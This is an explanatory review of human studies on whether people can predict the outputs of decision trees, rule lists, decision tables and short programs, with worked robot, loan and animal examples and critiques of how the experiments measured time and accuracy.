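# Can people predict what a decision tree, rule set or program will output? The human studies

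## Forward simulation and the kinds of model people are asked to trace

In machine learning, an interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. The standard examples are decision trees, collections of if-then rules and short programs, in contrast to neural networks, which compute their output from a very large number of numerical weights. Calling a model interpretable implies that a person given the model and an input can work out the output by hand. Some researchers have tested this by giving people a model, timing them and counting their mistakes. Most of this work concerns models that classify a single case, such as a loan application. Engineers also use trees, rules and programs to control machines, where the model picks actions repeatedly, and it is much less clear how well people can trace these models.

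Forward simulation means working out a model's output for a given input, using the model as shown. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described "simulatability", the property that makes this possible, as transparency in the strictest sense. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and, in "reasonable" time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton did not specify how long "reasonable" is, and he did not consider any family of models simulatable by default. He argued that a deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

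### One robot controller in five forms

Take an invented warehouse robot with three inputs: the charge of its battery, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and whether it carries a load. It has three possible actions: move forward, stop, or drive to the charger. As a decision tree, its logic looks like this:

```
distance < 1 m?
├─ yes: STOP
└─ no:  battery < 20%?
        ├─ no:  FORWARD
        └─ yes: carrying a load?
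                ├─ yes: FORWARD
                └─ no:  CHARGE
```

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. The reader starts at the top test (the root), takes the branch that fits the input, and continues until a leaf, which holds the output. Every possible value of the tested feature must fit exactly one branch (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023, *No silver bullet*), so each input follows one path. Path length is the number of tests the reader applies to reach the leaf, which is one for a robot close to a wall and three for a robot in the open with a low battery. Tree depth is the length of the longest path, here three, even when a question needs a shorter one. The branching factor, the number of branches leaving a test, is two.

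Lipton pointed out that a tree's total size can be much greater than its path length. A balanced tree with two branches at every test and 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests, but any one input meets only ten of them. Either quantity might make a tree hard for people, and model builders have to choose which to limit before studies have settled the question. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, adopts Lipton's definition and limits the maximum depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable.

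A rule list expresses the robot's logic more briefly:

```
1. If distance < 1 m, then STOP.
2. Else if battery < 20% and no load, then CHARGE.
3. Else FORWARD.
```

People read a rule list in order, and the first rule that matches gives the output. This keeps the rules short, but readers have to remember that rule 2 applies only if rule 1 did not. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), which calls rule lists "decision lists", gives the example of a medical model whose third rule states only body-mass index and age as conditions for predicting diabetes. That rule covers only patients to whom neither of the first two rules applies.

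Their alternative is the decision set, a collection of if-then rules with no order, each of which a person reads on its own. Every rule then has to carry all its conditions:

```
If distance < 1 m, then STOP.
If distance ≥ 1 m and battery < 20% and no load, then CHARGE.
If distance ≥ 1 m and battery ≥ 20%, then FORWARD.
If distance ≥ 1 m and carrying a load, then FORWARD.
```

Rules in a set can overlap. A loaded robot with a full battery matches both of the last two rules, which is harmless because they give the same output. But if the CHARGE rule did not include "distance ≥ 1 m", an unloaded robot with a low battery half a metre from a wall would match both STOP and CHARGE. Lakkaraju and colleagues add a tie-breaking function for such conflicts and a default label for inputs that match no rule. Across their datasets, the function or the default decided between 14% and 22% of cases. Marques-Silva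 and Ignatiev object that a set with conflicting rules does not define a classification function, and they know of no rigorous method that guarantees both an answer for every input and freedom from conflict. A person tracing the rules by hand may therefore also need the tie-breaking function.

A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the output for each.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
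|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | < 1 m | ≥ 1 m | ≥ 1 m | ≥ 1 m |
| Battery | – | ≥ 20% | < 20% | < 20% |
| Load | – | – | yes | no |
| **Action** | STOP | FORWARD | FORWARD | CHARGE |

A dash means that the value makes no difference in that column. The full table would have eight columns (2 × 2 × 2), and merging columns with the same action leaves four. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, reduced one credit-scoring table from 6,600 columns to 11. They allow only tables in which no case fits more than one column. They expected people to read such a table faster, and with fewer errors, than they could check a set of rules one by one, but they did not test this on people.

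Finally, a program, which a person executes line by line:

```
needs_charge = battery < 20 and not loaded
if distance < 1:
    action = "STOP"
elif needs_charge:
    action = "CHARGE"
else:
    action = "FORWARD"
```

The first line names a combination of conditions. Researchers call a recurring combination like this a cognitive chunk, which is explicit if it has a name and implicit if the model spells it out each time. The name shortens the later lines but also adds work. When the robot is half a metre from a wall, someone tracing the tree makes one test, while someone reading the program from the top may make three comparisons before reaching STOP.

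All five forms give the same action for every input, so if people are quicker or more accurate with one of them, the form must be the cause.

### Tracing, checking and changing an input

In forward simulation, a person traces a given input through a model to work out its output. Suppose the battery is at 15%, the obstacle is 2.5 m away and the robot carries a load. In the tree, the reader takes the "no" branch because 2.5 m is not below 1 m, then "yes" because 15% is below 20%, then "yes" again because the robot has a load, and reaches the leaf FORWARD. In the rule list, rule 1 fails on distance, rule 2 meets its battery condition but fails on the load, and rule 3 gives FORWARD. In the program, `needs_charge` is false because the robot is loaded, both later conditions are false, and the last line sets FORWARD.

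In a verification task, the person also receives a proposed output, such as CHARGE, and judges whether it agrees with the model. They can answer with a full trace or by going straight to the CHARGE leaf and looking for one condition that the input fails. The statement to check can also be general. For example, "A loaded robot never drives to the charger" is true of this model, and confirming it requires inspecting every route to CHARGE instead of following one input.

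In counterfactual simulation, people predict whether, or how, the output changes when part of the input changes. Removing the robot's load changes the output from FORWARD to CHARGE. Keeping the load and raising the battery from 15% to 60% leaves the output at FORWARD, even though the original trace went through the battery test. For this robot, a clear metre ahead and a load on board are enough to fix the output, so the battery level makes no difference. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that tree paths can contain any amount of such redundancy. A person can therefore trace a tree correctly and still be wrong about which inputs mattered.

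These tasks were proposed in response to loose standards for calling a model interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers would declare a class of models interpretable because "you'll know it when you see it", and then optimise within that class. The most direct evaluation they described has domain experts do the real task, which is expensive. The cheapest uses no people and scores a model by a formal proxy, such as sparsity, but the score is only as good as the human evidence for the proxy. Forward and counterfactual simulation fall in between, with real people but simplified tasks. Participants must reproduce the model's output whether or not it is true, so experimenters can use lay people and invented subject matter.

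Later studies have used different versions of the counterfactual task. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted people to say what must change for the model to give a desired output. For the loaded robot and the output CHARGE, the answer is "remove the load". *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still uses this version, in which the user alters an attribute to obtain a different prediction. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues supplied the change and asked whether it would affect the correctness of a recommended output. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable, because judging a given change takes at most two traces, whereas finding one requires searching backwards from the desired leaf.

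### Response time, accuracy and rated difficulty

Response time is the number of seconds from the display of a question to the submitted answer. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It should be compared with a baseline, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no verification questions right but only a third of forward-simulation questions about a robot with three equally likely actions. Rated difficulty is the participant's judgement of how hard a question was. Lage and colleagues collected it on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard) after each answer, before participants learned whether they were right.

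People can trade time for accuracy, so the instructions partly determine whether difficulty shows up as slower answers or more errors. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, because hurried participants in their pilot studies preferred to guess rather than risk not answering. In the main experiments on decision sets, some kinds of complexity significantly lengthened response times, but none significantly affected accuracy. The researchers attributed this to the instruction, which they described as "effectively pushing any effects into response time". That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the experiment with speed first. Unchanged accuracy under such instructions is weak evidence that a structure is harmless, since people who need extra time might make errors under a deadline.

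The synthetic runs in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) give some support to the worry. Sparse explanations were best for forward simulation under time pressure, but without it they worked only as well as faithful ones (those that stay close to the model's real behaviour).

Response times and ratings also have limitations. Lage and colleagues computed response times from correct answers only, so the times leave out the attempts where people got the answer wrong. Ratings are easy to collect, and in these experiments they largely followed response time. But the participants were crowd workers paid a fixed amount, and the longer technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), acknowledges that they may have disliked slow questions simply because those questions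 lowered their hourly pay.

### A model in view and a model out of sight

In those experiments, the rules, the input and a small dictionary of terms stayed on the screen while the participant worked, so a wrong answer meant the participant had misread something or made a mistake in tracing the rules. Many other studies use the word "simulation" for a different task, in which people never see the model and have to predict its output from examples or from an explanation of its behaviour.

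Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had undergraduates study 16 examples of a neural network's predictions and then predict its outputs on new inputs without looking back at the examples. Some students had trouble remembering what they had learned, so their scores depend on memory as well as on the explanations.

Research on language models has revived the version of the task in which the model is hidden. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a model's answer to one question and guesses its answer to a changed version of that question, first without an explanation and then with one. The improvement measures how much the explanation helps. It doesn't measure whether a person can execute a model, because the predictor never sees the model's workings. The robot equivalent would be to show someone a dozen logged decisions but not the tree, then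 ask what the robot does next, which even a perfectly careful person could get wrong.

### From a classifier to a policy

So far the robot's tree has worked as a classifier, and the task ends once the tree has assigned a label to an input. A policy maps the current state of an environment to an action, and is applied again at every time step. The tree becomes a policy when the robot runs it in a loop, because each action changes the next input.

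Classifiers can also affect their own inputs, as Lipton noted, although he restricted himself mainly to supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. His example is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at lower risk of death, which was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors used the model for triage, the patients would lose that treatment and the prediction would fail. Someone predicting a policy over several steps has to follow this kind of feedback, but a participant in a classification experiment never does.

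Let each forward move cover one metre, let every step cost one point of battery, and let the obstacle stay where it is. The robot from the earlier example then goes through these states:

| Step | Battery | Distance | Load | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 2.5 m | yes | FORWARD |
| 1 | 14% | 1.5 m | yes | FORWARD |
| 2 | 13% | 0.5 m | yes | STOP |
| 3 | 12% | 0.5 m | yes | STOP |

Such a sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. If $\pi$ is the policy and $T$ describes how the environment responds, the action at step $t$ is $a_t = \pi(s_t)$ and the next state is $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. A person can simulate a classifier using only the model on the page, but to predict a trajectory they also need $T$, which the tree doesn't contain. Errors can also build up, because a mistake at one step gives them the wrong state for the next.

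The table also shows that from step 2 onward the robot stands in front of the obstacle until its battery is empty, because it cannot move forward and the tree never sends a loaded robot to the charger. No single question about the tree would reveal this, so a participant could answer all four rows correctly, one at a time, and not notice.

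## One classifier shown as a table, a tree and a set of rules

Mues, Huysmans and colleagues predicted in 2004 that people would read a decision table faster, and with fewer errors, than a set of rules. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger, Mues and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary decision trees and two kinds of rules by measuring people's accuracy, response time and confidence in their answers. Tables did significantly better on all three measures. Participants also clearly preferred tables when they voted afterwards on ease of use.

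Other studies rank the formats differently, partly because they gave people different tasks, so a table is not necessarily the most readable way to write down a classifier.

### The four formats

Suppose an invented lender approves a loan only if the applicant has a steady income and has missed no payments. Every format can express this in a few lines:

```
DECISION TABLE
Steady income      no       yes      yes
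Missed payments    –        yes      no
Loan               REFUSE   REFUSE   APPROVE

BINARY TREE
steady income?  no: REFUSE
                yes: missed payments?  yes: REFUSE / no: APPROVE

PROPOSITIONAL RULES
If steady income = yes and missed payments = no, then APPROVE.
Otherwise REFUSE.

OBLIQUE RULES
If 3 × (steady income) − 2 × (missed payments) ≥ 2, then APPROVE.
Otherwise REFUSE.
```

A propositional rule is an ordinary if-then rule in which each condition tests one feature. An oblique rule compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. In this example, yes counts as 1 and no as 0.

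All four versions of the classifier give REFUSE for an applicant with a steady income who has missed payments. In the table, only the middle column fits this applicant. In the tree, the reader takes the "yes" branch twice. The propositional rule fails on its second condition. For the oblique rule, the reader has to calculate 3 − 2 = 1, which is below 2.

An oblique rule can always be rewritten in the other formats if its inputs are yes-or-no, but not always if they are numerical. A rule such as "income − 3 × debt ≥ 10" has a slanted boundary (hence "oblique"), which a tree or table that tests one feature at a time can only approximate with a staircase-shaped one.

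### What the students had to do

According to *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats, and the models had two possible outputs. The students classified an input (forward simulation), checked whether a model agreed with a statement (verification), and judged whether two models were equivalent, meaning that both give the same output for every possible input. One input on which the models differ is enough to rule out equivalence, but confirming it requires covering every possible input.

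Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues report in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* that the students answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence when the model was larger. The students also found logical questions, such as checking a statement, considerably harder than classifying an input. They were good at telling which questions were difficult, which gives their confidence scores some credibility.

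Huysmans and colleagues inferred that a model loses its practical use beyond a certain level of complexity. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) note in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that the effect of size was weaker in parts of the study. Size is a crude measure, and later experiments on trees varied size and path length separately.

A "significant" difference is one that chance is unlikely to have produced. It may still be small, so someone choosing between a table and a tree needs to know how many errors or seconds the choice would save.

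### Why a table might be quicker, and when it stops being so

The tables that did best were single-hit tables, in which exactly one column fits any input. A reader who finds a matching column can stop, because no other column can match. Each feature also has its own row, so the reader can go down the rows and cross off columns. In written rules, the same feature can appear anywhere, so the reader has to look for it again in every rule.

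This explains an advantage over rules better than an advantage over trees, because each input also reaches exactly one leaf in a tree, and the reader can ignore every feature that is not on the path. If tables beat trees, the other two tasks are the more likely reason. To check the statement "applicants who have missed payments never get a loan", someone with a table looks along one row and reads the outputs below it. In a large tree, the same test may appear in several branches, and the reader has to check all of them. Comparing two tables is also fairly mechanical if their rows are in the same order.

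If that explanation is right, the best format should depend on the task. Piltaver and colleagues report that the experiment gave this idea only limited support, so it is still unclear why the tables performed best.

Whatever advantage tables have, they get much larger as conditions are added. A full table for $n$ yes-or-no conditions has $2^n$ columns, which is 1,024 for ten conditions. Merging columns can shrink a table enormously, as it did for the credit-scoring table that Mues and colleagues cut to 11 columns, but the reduction depends on the classifier.

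If the lender approves anyone who meets at least two of three criteria, the table has six columns after merging. The propositional version needs three rules and a default, and the oblique version is one rule that compares the number of criteria met with 2. If the lender instead requires at least five of ten criteria, merging columns one criterion at a time leaves 462, and the propositional version has 252 rules. The oblique version is still one rule, with ten terms to add. The business students did better with tables than with oblique rules on the models they saw, but oblique rules would probably work better for a classifier that essentially counts things, because a person can count to ten far more quickly than they can search 462 columns.

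### Decision sets against rule lists

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared decision sets with rule lists, training both on the same medical data. Their participants were 47 students in a data mining course at Stanford, who already knew how if-then-else structures work. Each student answered twelve questions about either a decision set or a rule list.

Ten of the questions were true-or-false. Each gave a few facts about a hypothetical patient and asked whether those facts were enough to be "absolutely sure" of a particular disease. The other two asked for a written description of all the patients to whom the model assigns a given disease.

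| | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Mean time per true-or-false question | 28 s | 36 s |
| Descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Mean time per correct description | 113 s | 397 s |
| Mean length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |

Some correct answers to the true-or-false questions will have been guesses, so the gap in what students knew is wider than the gap in their scores. If students either knew the answer or guessed at random, a score of 82% means they knew about 64% of the answers, and a score of 97% means they knew about 94%.

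In their descriptions, many readers of the list forgot that a rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed. Some described one disease in terms of another, writing for example that a patient without a lung cancer diagnosis probably has depression. To write a correct description, they had to restate the list as conditions that don't depend on earlier rules, which is how a decision set is already written.

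No question gave a patient's full details and asked for the model's diagnosis, so neither task was forward simulation. A rule list has an advantage on that task because the reader can stop at the first match. With a decision set, the reader must also check whether a rule for a different disease matches. The true-or-false questions have the same problem, since a patient who meets every condition of a lung cancer rule might also match a depression rule, and the tie-breaking function would then decide the diagnosis. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that their questions had unambiguous answers but do not explain how they treated such overlaps.

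Different algorithms learned the two models, so they also differed in more than format. They had about the same number of rules (12 in the set, 11 in the list), but the set had rules for all six diseases, while the list had none for two rare blood cancers. The average rule length was 3.2 conditions in the set and 8.5 in the list. For the list, the researchers counted the conditions of all earlier rules as part of each rule. The example list at the start of their paper has six rules with ten conditions in total, which averages fewer than two per rule as printed but nearly seven by this method. The method suits the task of describing a whole class, but it overstates the work of tracing one patient who matches the second rule.

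*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) has a similar problem. It found its own kind of rule set easier to use than competing rule-based models, as measured by correct answers and response time, but its models were also smaller and used fewer features. Results like these are good evidence for a complete method, including the algorithm that learns the model, but weaker evidence about the format.

### Preferring a format and predicting with it

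Some of the studies that favour trees collected opinions. In *User-oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability* (Allahyari and Lavesson, 2011), students compared pairs of models from three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms. Piltaver and colleagues report that the students judged trees more comprehensible than rules, but nobody measured whether the students could use trees more accurately.

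Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues (1992) wrote *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree* for systems analysts, who use both formats to set out conditional logic for programmers and to check it with users. They argued that any comparison should take account of the reader's cognitive style, ability and background. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, cite the study as finding that users preferred trees to tables in games. This is the reverse of the 2011 ranking, but the two results conflict only if users also made better predictions with trees, rather than just liking them more.

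People can prefer the format they perform worse with. In *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables* (Halverson, 1993), thirty undergraduates wrote both rules and tables over eight weeks. At the end, their rules were significantly more complete and more correct than their tables, but they still preferred tables.

Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. In their experiments, 390 crowd workers made nearly 3,000 judgements, mostly about which of two rules was more plausible. Short rules had no general advantage, and in two of the four subject areas people tended to find the longer rule more plausible. A longer rule can seem better justified even though it takes more work to apply.

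Designers sometimes choose an explanation format because users prefer it. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, participants preferred decision trees to two other kinds of explanation, so the researchers used trees in the next round of testing. They cautioned that this preference did not show that trees improved understanding or clinical performance.

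### How far the 2011 ranking carries

Of these results, the one from Huysmans and colleagues is the most relevant to forward simulation, because their study included that task and measured accuracy and time. Tables did best in the study, but that isn't enough to show that tables are more readable.

The students were new to every format, so the experiment measured both how quickly people learn a format and how well they read it. Halverson's results with undergraduates suggest that practice can change how the formats rank. After four weeks, the students covered cases more consistently with tables, and by eight weeks their work was more complete and correct with rules. They were writing rather than reading, and the two skills do not always go together, but the results are still a reason not to assume that an engineer who works with trees every day would do better with a table. Knowledge of the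 subject might also matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the 2011 study does not report whether its participants had any, and that a lack of it could explain why they did worse with larger models.

Layout may also explain some of the gap between tables and rules. *RuleMatrix* (2018), a paper on a visual display for rule lists, notes that earlier studies had all presented rules as plain text. A table keeps each feature in one row, and a tree is a diagram. Plain text lacks this visual structure, although a designer could easily align the rules' conditions or highlight the ones that an input meets.

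Which format does best overall also depends on the choice of tasks. Classifying an input requires reading only one path of the tree or one column of the table, while judging equivalence requires reading the whole model, so an average over both depends on how many questions of each kind the experimenter includes. Only the classification questions are relevant to someone who just wants to know what a model will output for a particular case.

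Finally, the models had only two outputs. A reader who can rule out APPROVE knows that the answer is REFUSE, and a rule set can describe one class and cover the other with a default. With the warehouse robot's three actions, ruling out STOP still leaves two possibilities. With more outputs, fewer neighbouring columns have the same result and can be merged, so the table may also be larger.

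## Classification trees with different numbers of leaves and path lengths

Business students made more mistakes with larger models in the 2011 comparison of tables, trees and rules. But a larger tree usually has both more leaves and longer paths, and either could be the cause. Piltaver and colleagues tried to separate the two in a survey of 98 questions about trees that classify animals. Sixty-nine people took part, and 52 answered every question. Path length had the strongest effect on how long people took to answer, while the number of leaves best predicted how difficult they thought a whole tree was.

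### Four tasks about animals

The trees sort animals into seven classes, using features such as milk, feathers and the number of legs. Every feature except the number of legs is yes-or-no. This is the survey's basic tree, with seven leaves and a depth of five:

```
milk?
├─ yes: MAMMAL
└─ no:  feathers?
        ├─ yes: BIRD
        └─ no:  fins?
                ├─ yes: FISH
                └─ no:  backbone?
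                        ├─ yes: aquatic?
                        │       ├─ yes: AMPHIBIAN
                        │       └─ no:  REPTILE
                        └─ no:  airborne?
                                ├─ yes: INSECT
                                └─ no:  MOLLUSC
```

The survey used eleven trees of this kind, with 3 to 10 leaves, two to four branches at each test, and depths of up to seven. The article gives the smallest depth as two, but its smallest tree has four nodes, which must be one test and three leaves. For one of the tasks, the researchers built four extra trees, the largest with 11 leaves.

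The classify task was forward simulation. Participants saw a tree next to a table of ten features of an animal and chose the animal's class from a menu. For a frog, they would answer "no" to milk, feathers and fins, then "yes" to backbone and aquatic, and reach AMPHIBIAN after five tests, compared with one test for a cow.

The explain task was the version of counterfactual simulation in which people have to find the change themselves. In one question, participants were given a description of a fish and had to work out what would make the tree classify it as an amphibian. They marked each feature as "different", "unchanged" or "irrelevant". In the tree above, fins must be different, milk, feathers, backbone and aquatic must stay unchanged, and all other features are irrelevant.

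In the validate task, participants judged whether a statement was true of a tree. For example, the statement that reptiles are aquatic and have no feathers is false of the tree above, because REPTILE is on the "no" branch of the aquatic test.

In the discover task, participants looked for an unusual property of a class. The extra trees showed how many animals of that class reached each node. In one tree, 17 of the 20 birds took the "yes" branch of the airborne test and three took the "no" branch, so the unusual property was being non-airborne. Participants had to search a tree for a pattern but did not have to predict an output.

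| Task | Questions | People | Mean time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 30 | 69 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | 18 | 52 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | 23 | 52 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | 8 | 52 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

The tree stayed visible during all four tasks, and timing started when it appeared. In the remaining 19 questions, participants gave opinions about whole trees.

Someone guessing at random would get half of the validate questions right, but only one in seven of the classify questions. Correcting for guessing lowers the validate score to about 92%, so the validate task was harder than the uncorrected score makes it look.

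The times for the explain task include a lot of clicking. A classify question needed one menu choice, but an explain question needed one for every test on the path. In a pilot with 18 people, Piltaver and colleagues estimated that each choice took 1 to 2.5 seconds, so a path of length five adds 5 to 12.5 seconds. Response times would therefore rise with path length even if the thinking got no harder. Clicking doesn't explain why people got 12.3% of the explain questions wrong but only 2.4% of the classify questions, although an answer with five parts also gives them more chances to make a mistake.

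### Why a big tree can be quick to use

To isolate one property of a tree, Piltaver and colleagues compared each person's answers to pairs of questions. For example, the two questions might differ by one step in path length but have the same number of leaves and the same branching factor. In the classify task, a longer path significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated difficulty in 16 of 18.

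These counts show that the effect is consistent but not how many seconds an extra test adds. The pilot gives an idea of the range, with average times from 8.6 seconds for the quickest classify question to 31.4 seconds for the slowest.

This fits Lipton's point that an input meets only the tests on its own path. Someone who reads that an animal gives milk can stop at once, however many leaves the rest of the tree has. Extra leaves slowed people down in the classify task, but only when the question was not trivial, and the statistical evidence was generally weaker than for path length. It is unclear why leaves that the reader never visits should add any time. Perhaps a crowded drawing makes a long path harder to follow by eye.

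The number of leaves was closer in importance to path length in the validate and discover tasks, where people have to inspect more of the tree. The largest binary tree, for instance, has two leaves for molluscs, so a reader checking a general claim about molluscs has to find both and follow both paths.

Branching factor also had no effect on trivial questions and some effect on harder ones. This effect is hard to interpret because the original features were yes-or-no, so the researchers combined features to make tests with three or four branches. The resulting branches had labels such as "backbone aquatic no fins". The wider trees had shorter paths, but a single step could involve three facts about the animal. When participants compared a binary tree with a three-branch version, 42% saw at most a slight difference. Half of the others clearly preferred the binary tree, and half the wider one.

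Tree depth seemed to have little effect of its own, but the evidence is thin. It comes from opinions about one pair of trees, both with nine leaves and three branches at each test, one with a depth of two and the other four. Only 29% of participants noticed more than a slight difference, and they split about evenly over which tree was easier. Piltaver and colleagues did not analyse tree depth in the timed tasks because they had very few pairs of trees that differed only in depth. Still, the path length result suggests that limiting a tree's depth only limits how long the slowest questions take, and most questions may need far fewer tests than the limit allows.

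### Accuracy on easy questions about familiar animals

Longer paths went with more errors in every task except classify, but none of these effects was statistically significant. The survey had little chance of detecting an effect in the classify task, because participants made only about 50 errors in 2,070 answers, fewer than two per question. A paired comparison would reach the usual threshold for significance only if at least six people got the short-path question right and the long-path question wrong, and nobody did the reverse. The result therefore doesn't rule out that longer paths cause more errors.

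Participants also had a reason to be both quick and careful. After each task, they saw a table comparing their performance with that of the best, average and worst participants, and in later interviews they described the survey as a competition. Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy first. Both studies still found that complexity affected people's speed more clearly than their accuracy.

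Piltaver and colleagues chose animals so that unfamiliar subject matter would not hinder participants, but people may therefore know the answer without using the tree. A sample question from the pilot describes an animal that has hair and four legs and produces milk, which most people would immediately call a mammal. Prior knowledge may therefore account for some of the 97.6%. In a test of forward simulation, it helps if the model is sometimes wrong about the world, because then only people who follow the model will predict its output correctly.

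The choice of animals also affects the path length result. In every binary tree used for classification, mammals are one test from the root and birds are two. In the larger trees, reptiles, insects and molluscs are near the bottom. Questions with long paths were therefore usually about less familiar animals, and this might explain some of the extra time. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since each additional test requires another look at the table of features.

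Finally, the trees were small. None of the eleven received an average rating of "difficult to comprehend", and Piltaver and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to large trees.

### Negated statements

Some statements in the validate task were negated. People took longer to check these, found them harder and made more errors. According to Piltaver and colleagues, negation had a larger effect than adding leaves, lengthening the path or increasing the branching factor, although the main text of their article gives no figures for it.

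Negation plausibly adds a step. To check the invented statement "reptiles are not aquatic" against the basic tree, someone has to find REPTILE, see that it is on the "no" branch of the aquatic test, and then work out that a "no" in the tree makes a "not" in the statement true. With "reptiles are aquatic", they can compare the statement with the branch directly.

Piltaver and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid negated statements in models wherever possible. This goes beyond their evidence, because the negation was in the statements that people checked, and the trees didn't change. But it fits Lakkaraju and colleagues' finding that many readers of a rule list forgot its unwritten "and none of the earlier rules applies". Both results suggest that negation is difficult whether it is written out or implied. However, neither experiment compared two versions of a model that differed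 only in how many negations they contained.

### Experts and students

The 52 people who finished the survey were 26 students, 19 experts with doctorates in data mining, and seven other IT specialists. All the students had taken at least an introductory course in data mining.

In the classify task, the experts got 99% right with a median time of 13 seconds. The students were about two seconds slower and three times as likely to make a mistake. The accuracy gap was much wider in the explain task, where the experts got 96% right and the students 83%. In the discover task, the scores were 89% and 64%. The two groups did equally well in the validate task.

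These differences may understate the advantage of expertise. Another 17 people, 15 of them students, answered only the classify questions. If the students who stopped early were the ones who found the trees hardest, the students who went on to the explain and discover tasks were better than average.

The gap between experts and students depends on the task. Both groups could nearly always follow an input to its leaf, but the students had much more trouble saying what would have to change for the input to reach a different leaf, which a rejected loan applicant, for example, might well want to know. Results from experts can therefore be misleading about other users on some tasks but not others.

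### How the tree looks on the page

Participants also compared pairs of trees side by side and rated the difference on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means that the trees are equally comprehensible. The average ratings were:

| Preferred version | Alternative | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn tree | Same tree as indented plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
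| Drawing with colour and pie charts | Plainer drawing | 1.1 |
| Short branches on the left, long ones on the right | Random arrangement | 0.56 |

Participants considered the difference between the plain-text tree and the drawn one larger than the difference between four leaves and ten, even though the plain-text and drawn trees contained the same tests. This adds to the suspicion that layout contributed to the poor results for written rules in earlier comparisons of formats.

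The ratings are opinions, and nobody timed people using the alternative versions. Participants had also worked with one style of drawing in the first part of the survey, and Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made them favour it. The pie charts show each class's share of the animals at each node. This could help someone find the right leaf by its colour, but forward simulation doesn't require it.

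### Two scores for a whole tree

An algorithm that learns trees can't ask people about every candidate, so it needs a score that it can calculate. Most algorithms that consider comprehensibility at all use a simple measure of size, such as the number of leaves. Piltaver and colleagues proposed two scores that take path length into account:

$$c_1 = \sum_{l=1}^{n} w_l\, d_l \qquad\qquad c_2 = \sum_{l=1}^{n} w_l \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{path}(\text{root},\,l)} b_i$$

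Here $n$ is the number of leaves, $d_l$ is the path length to leaf $l$, and $b_i$ is the number of branches at test $i$. The weight $w_l$ expresses how much leaf $l$ matters. The first score, $c_1$, adds up the path lengths to all the leaves. The second, $c_2$, adds up the branches at every test along each path, so a test with four branches counts twice as much as one with two.

With all the weights set to 1, these are the scores for three trees with four leaves:

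| Tree | Path lengths | $c_1$ | $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, two branches per test | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 |
| Lopsided, two branches per test | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 4 + 6 + 6 = 18 |
| One test with four branches | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 |

The warehouse robot's tree has the lopsided shape, which is slightly more difficult than a balanced tree by both scores. In any binary tree, $c_2$ is twice $c_1$, so the two scores can rank trees differently only when a tree has tests with more than two outcomes. For example, a single four-way test is half as difficult as the balanced tree by $c_1$, but equally difficult by $c_2$.

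The weights can change the order. The survey's binary tree with four leaves is lopsided, and tests for milk, then feathers, then a backbone. Of the 101 animals in the data, 41 give milk, 20 have feathers, and the other 40 need all three tests. If each leaf's weight is its share of the animals, $c_1$ becomes the average path length:

$$c_1 = \frac{41 \times 1 + 20 \times 2 + 40 \times 3}{101} \approx 1.99$$

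A balanced tree would score exactly 2, so the lopsided tree is no longer worse. This is why the survey's main design advice is to put the most common and most important cases near the root. For a control policy, the weights would have to reflect how often the policy reaches each leaf, which depends on its earlier actions. A robot stuck in front of an obstacle, for example, uses the shortest path in its tree at every step.

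Piltaver and colleagues checked the scores against participants' average ratings of how difficult each of the eleven trees was to comprehend:

| Score | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| $c_2$, weighted by share of animals | 0.94 |
| $c_2$, unweighted | 0.90 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| $c_1$, unweighted | 0.74 |
| Tree depth | 0.57 |
| Branching factor | 0.17 |

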